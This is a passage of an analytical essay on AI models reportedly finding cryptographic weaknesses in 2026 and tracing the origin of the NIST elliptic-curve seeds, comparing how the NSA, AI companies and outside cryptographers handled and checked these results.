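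The public learned of all this in one confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe that week day by day in *The world is not ending*.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a theoretical attack on lattice-based post-quantum standards | The mathematics |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies | The advice, but not the main reason for it |
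| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" | Only whether attacks follow |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say their unreleased models found weaknesses in current cryptography | Nothing about the weaknesses themselves |

The lattice attack and the undisclosed weaknesses are separate discoveries, but they allow a rough comparison of open and secret handling. Anthropic had shown the lattice work to outside cryptographers before publishing it. Independent experts soon said that the attack wasn't practical, and the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Nobody outside a small circle could assess the undisclosed weaknesses. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards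 or said how severe the weaknesses are. Rumours spread that RSA had been broken, bitcoin plunged, and a US official felt obliged to tell Axios that "people don't need to hoard food".

Some experts had meanwhile reassured people that RSA was unaffected. They were right about the lattice papers, which don't concern RSA, but they couldn't judge a result they hadn't seen.

On 2 December, NSA (2026) urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move immediately, while the government's joint statement played down any immediate danger. Both can be sound advice, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once an attack exists. Under a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, data that must stay secret for x years, and whose encryption takes y years to replace, is at risk if a practical attack arrives in less than x + y years. A ministry that must protect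 its files for ten years and needs four years to change systems should worry about any attack in the next 14 years.

The NSA's technical guidance gives a further hint. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it tells operators to remove several common methods that the government hasn't approved, but suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where they can't yet upgrade. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend a longer key if it thought RSA was completely broken. By the usual estimates, 3,072-bit RSA is about 65,000 times harder to break than the common 2,048-bit version. If a new method made both 10,000 times easier to break, the longer key would still be a little stronger than the shorter one was before. The guidance would make sense if RSA had a weakness of that kind, but it doesn't show that RSA has one.

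People with inside information have vouched for the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, who called it both "new" and "valid". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said people should assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These endorsements are stronger evidence if each organisation checked the mathematics itself than if they all heard the same summary. The NSA briefed the NCSC, and Prince said of Cloudflare's briefing only that the company was "briefed on something".

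The companies' own plans may be better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, because carrying them out will be expensive. An order that President Trump signed in June gave government agencies until 2035 to finish changing to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they would bring their own changeover forward by years, to the first half of 2027.

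### What the NSA may already have had

Outsiders have long assumed, with good reason, that the NSA leads in code-breaking. In 1990 the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and found that the American standard cipher of the 1970s resisted it surprisingly well. IBM, which designed the cipher, later disclosed that its team had known the method by 1974, about 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it, and had kept it secret after talks with the NSA.

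In 2026 two companies separately reached results that the NSA thought serious enough for a public warning. So a company with a strong enough model can now work at a level that matters to the agency, at least in mathematics. Mathematics is the part of the agency's work that needs the fewest secrets. A mathematician can study RSA without intercepted messages, a list of targets or experience of hiding in a network, so the results don't show that companies have caught up in work that requires these things.

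It is much harder to tell whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first. The agency might have been surprised, or it might have known for years and warned the public only because two companies had now found the weaknesses and China might be next. The request to pause research fits either explanation, since the agency would want a pause whether it was protecting an old advantage or containing a new danger.

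The warning is therefore only weak evidence that the NSA didn't already have the results. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50 per cent chance that it had them, and puts the chance of a warning at 80 per cent if it did and 90 per cent if it didn't. After the warning, the chance that the NSA already had them falls only to 47 per cent. Whitehouse's word "new" is somewhat stronger evidence, because his agency works closely with the NSA. But he may have meant new to the public, and an official who knew of an old secret would not have revealed it in an interview.

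The NSA's past choices are just as hard to interpret. In 2015 it dropped P-256, a very common elliptic curve, from its list of algorithms approved for classified systems, and cryptographers argued over whether it knew of a weakness. It may only have wanted a bigger safety margin.

Estimates of uplift depend on whether the NSA already had the results. If it did, the models gave the agency nothing new, though they gave their developers a great deal. Otherwise, the models advanced what the world's leading code-breakers could do. Only the agency can say which is true, and doing so would reveal part of its own baseline.

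The dispute over the pause is about how long others would take to catch up. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions. According to Geo News, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a rule that it must see significant code-breaking results first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would carry on regardless and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

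If that estimate is right, a long pause would use up most of the American lead, but a short one could still help if organisations used the time to replace their encryption. The proposed rules might also prevent uncleared cryptographers, including many foreign ones, from checking the results, or even from reading their own work once it was classified. And letting the agency that breaks codes look first would give it a head start over everyone who depends on those codes.

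It is not yet clear who was right about the December warning. No attack using the weaknesses has come to light, but only a few days have passed, so the warning could be a false alarm or the threat could be slow to develop.

### Where the NSA's seeds came from

The origin of the NSA's elliptic-curve seeds allows a much clearer comparison, because anyone can check the answer. An elliptic curve used in cryptography has the equation y² = x³ + ax + b. For a standard adopted in 2000, the NSA supplied *seeds*, which are 160-bit numbers, without explaining where it got them. The designers obtained b by putting each seed through a *hash function*, which scrambles its input in a way nobody can practically reverse.

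The hashing was meant to show that nobody had chosen b to suit themselves. But if the NSA had secretly known of a weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until one produced a weak curve. Some people therefore suspected a backdoor. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people searching for the seeds' origin tried to guess the phrase.

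On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, as he explained in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

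His check consists of running the generator from the stated starting point and seeing whether it produces the published seed, so it doesn't require trusting Anthropic or the NSA. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so even someone who had tried a trillion starting points would have had only about one chance in 10³⁶ of matching a given seed by luck.

The people who thought the seeds had not been rigged now look right, and the best-known clue from inside the agency turned out to be wrong. This is a concern for anyone who relies on veterans' memories for a baseline, because secrecy may cause an agency to lose track of the answer itself.

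The discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't rule one out, because the NSA could have tried many clock readings and kept one that produced a weak curve. If the clock counted whole seconds and the agency could use any reading from one year, it would have had about 31.5 million seeds to choose from. The standard also required curves with a prime number of points, which leaves under 200,000 usable ones at the 256-bit size. Among those, the agency could have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in 10,000, but almost certainly not one with a weakness that affects one in a billion. Someone who can replay the generator could narrow the possibilities further by checking whether the NSA took the first usable curve or passed over others.

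Even if the NSA chose its seeds honestly, elliptic curves in general could still be unsafe. If Prince's advice reflects what he heard in the briefing, the December weaknesses may affect all of them.

The half-hour is also a poor measure of uplift. Nobody recorded how long people had spent on the puzzle, and much of that time went into guessing phrases that had never existed. The model may have succeeded mainly because it tried a different idea.

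### How far three cases go

These cases show that an AI company can find a weakness that the NSA takes seriously, and that outsiders can settle a question about the agency's past without its help. But three cases are too few to show how often either side is right. Even a source that was right only 40 per cent of the time would get three independent questions all right about one time in 16.

These three cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They became public because of a legal order, a warning to millions of organisations and a puzzle with a published answer to match. If the NSA correctly judged another model harmless, or secretly stopped a real danger, outsiders would not know. Companies held much of the secret knowledge too, so comparing only agencies with the open community leaves them out. Anthropic decided who read the paper on Fable 5, and Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their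 code-breaking methods secret.

A fair comparison would need both sides to answer the same question before anyone knew the outcome. The question might be how many months a given model will take to increase successful attacks on hospitals by half. An agency could do this without revealing its forecast early. It could add a long random number to the forecast, publish a hash of the whole text, and release the text two years later. Anyone could then run the same hash function on the text and confirm that the agency hadn't changed its answer.
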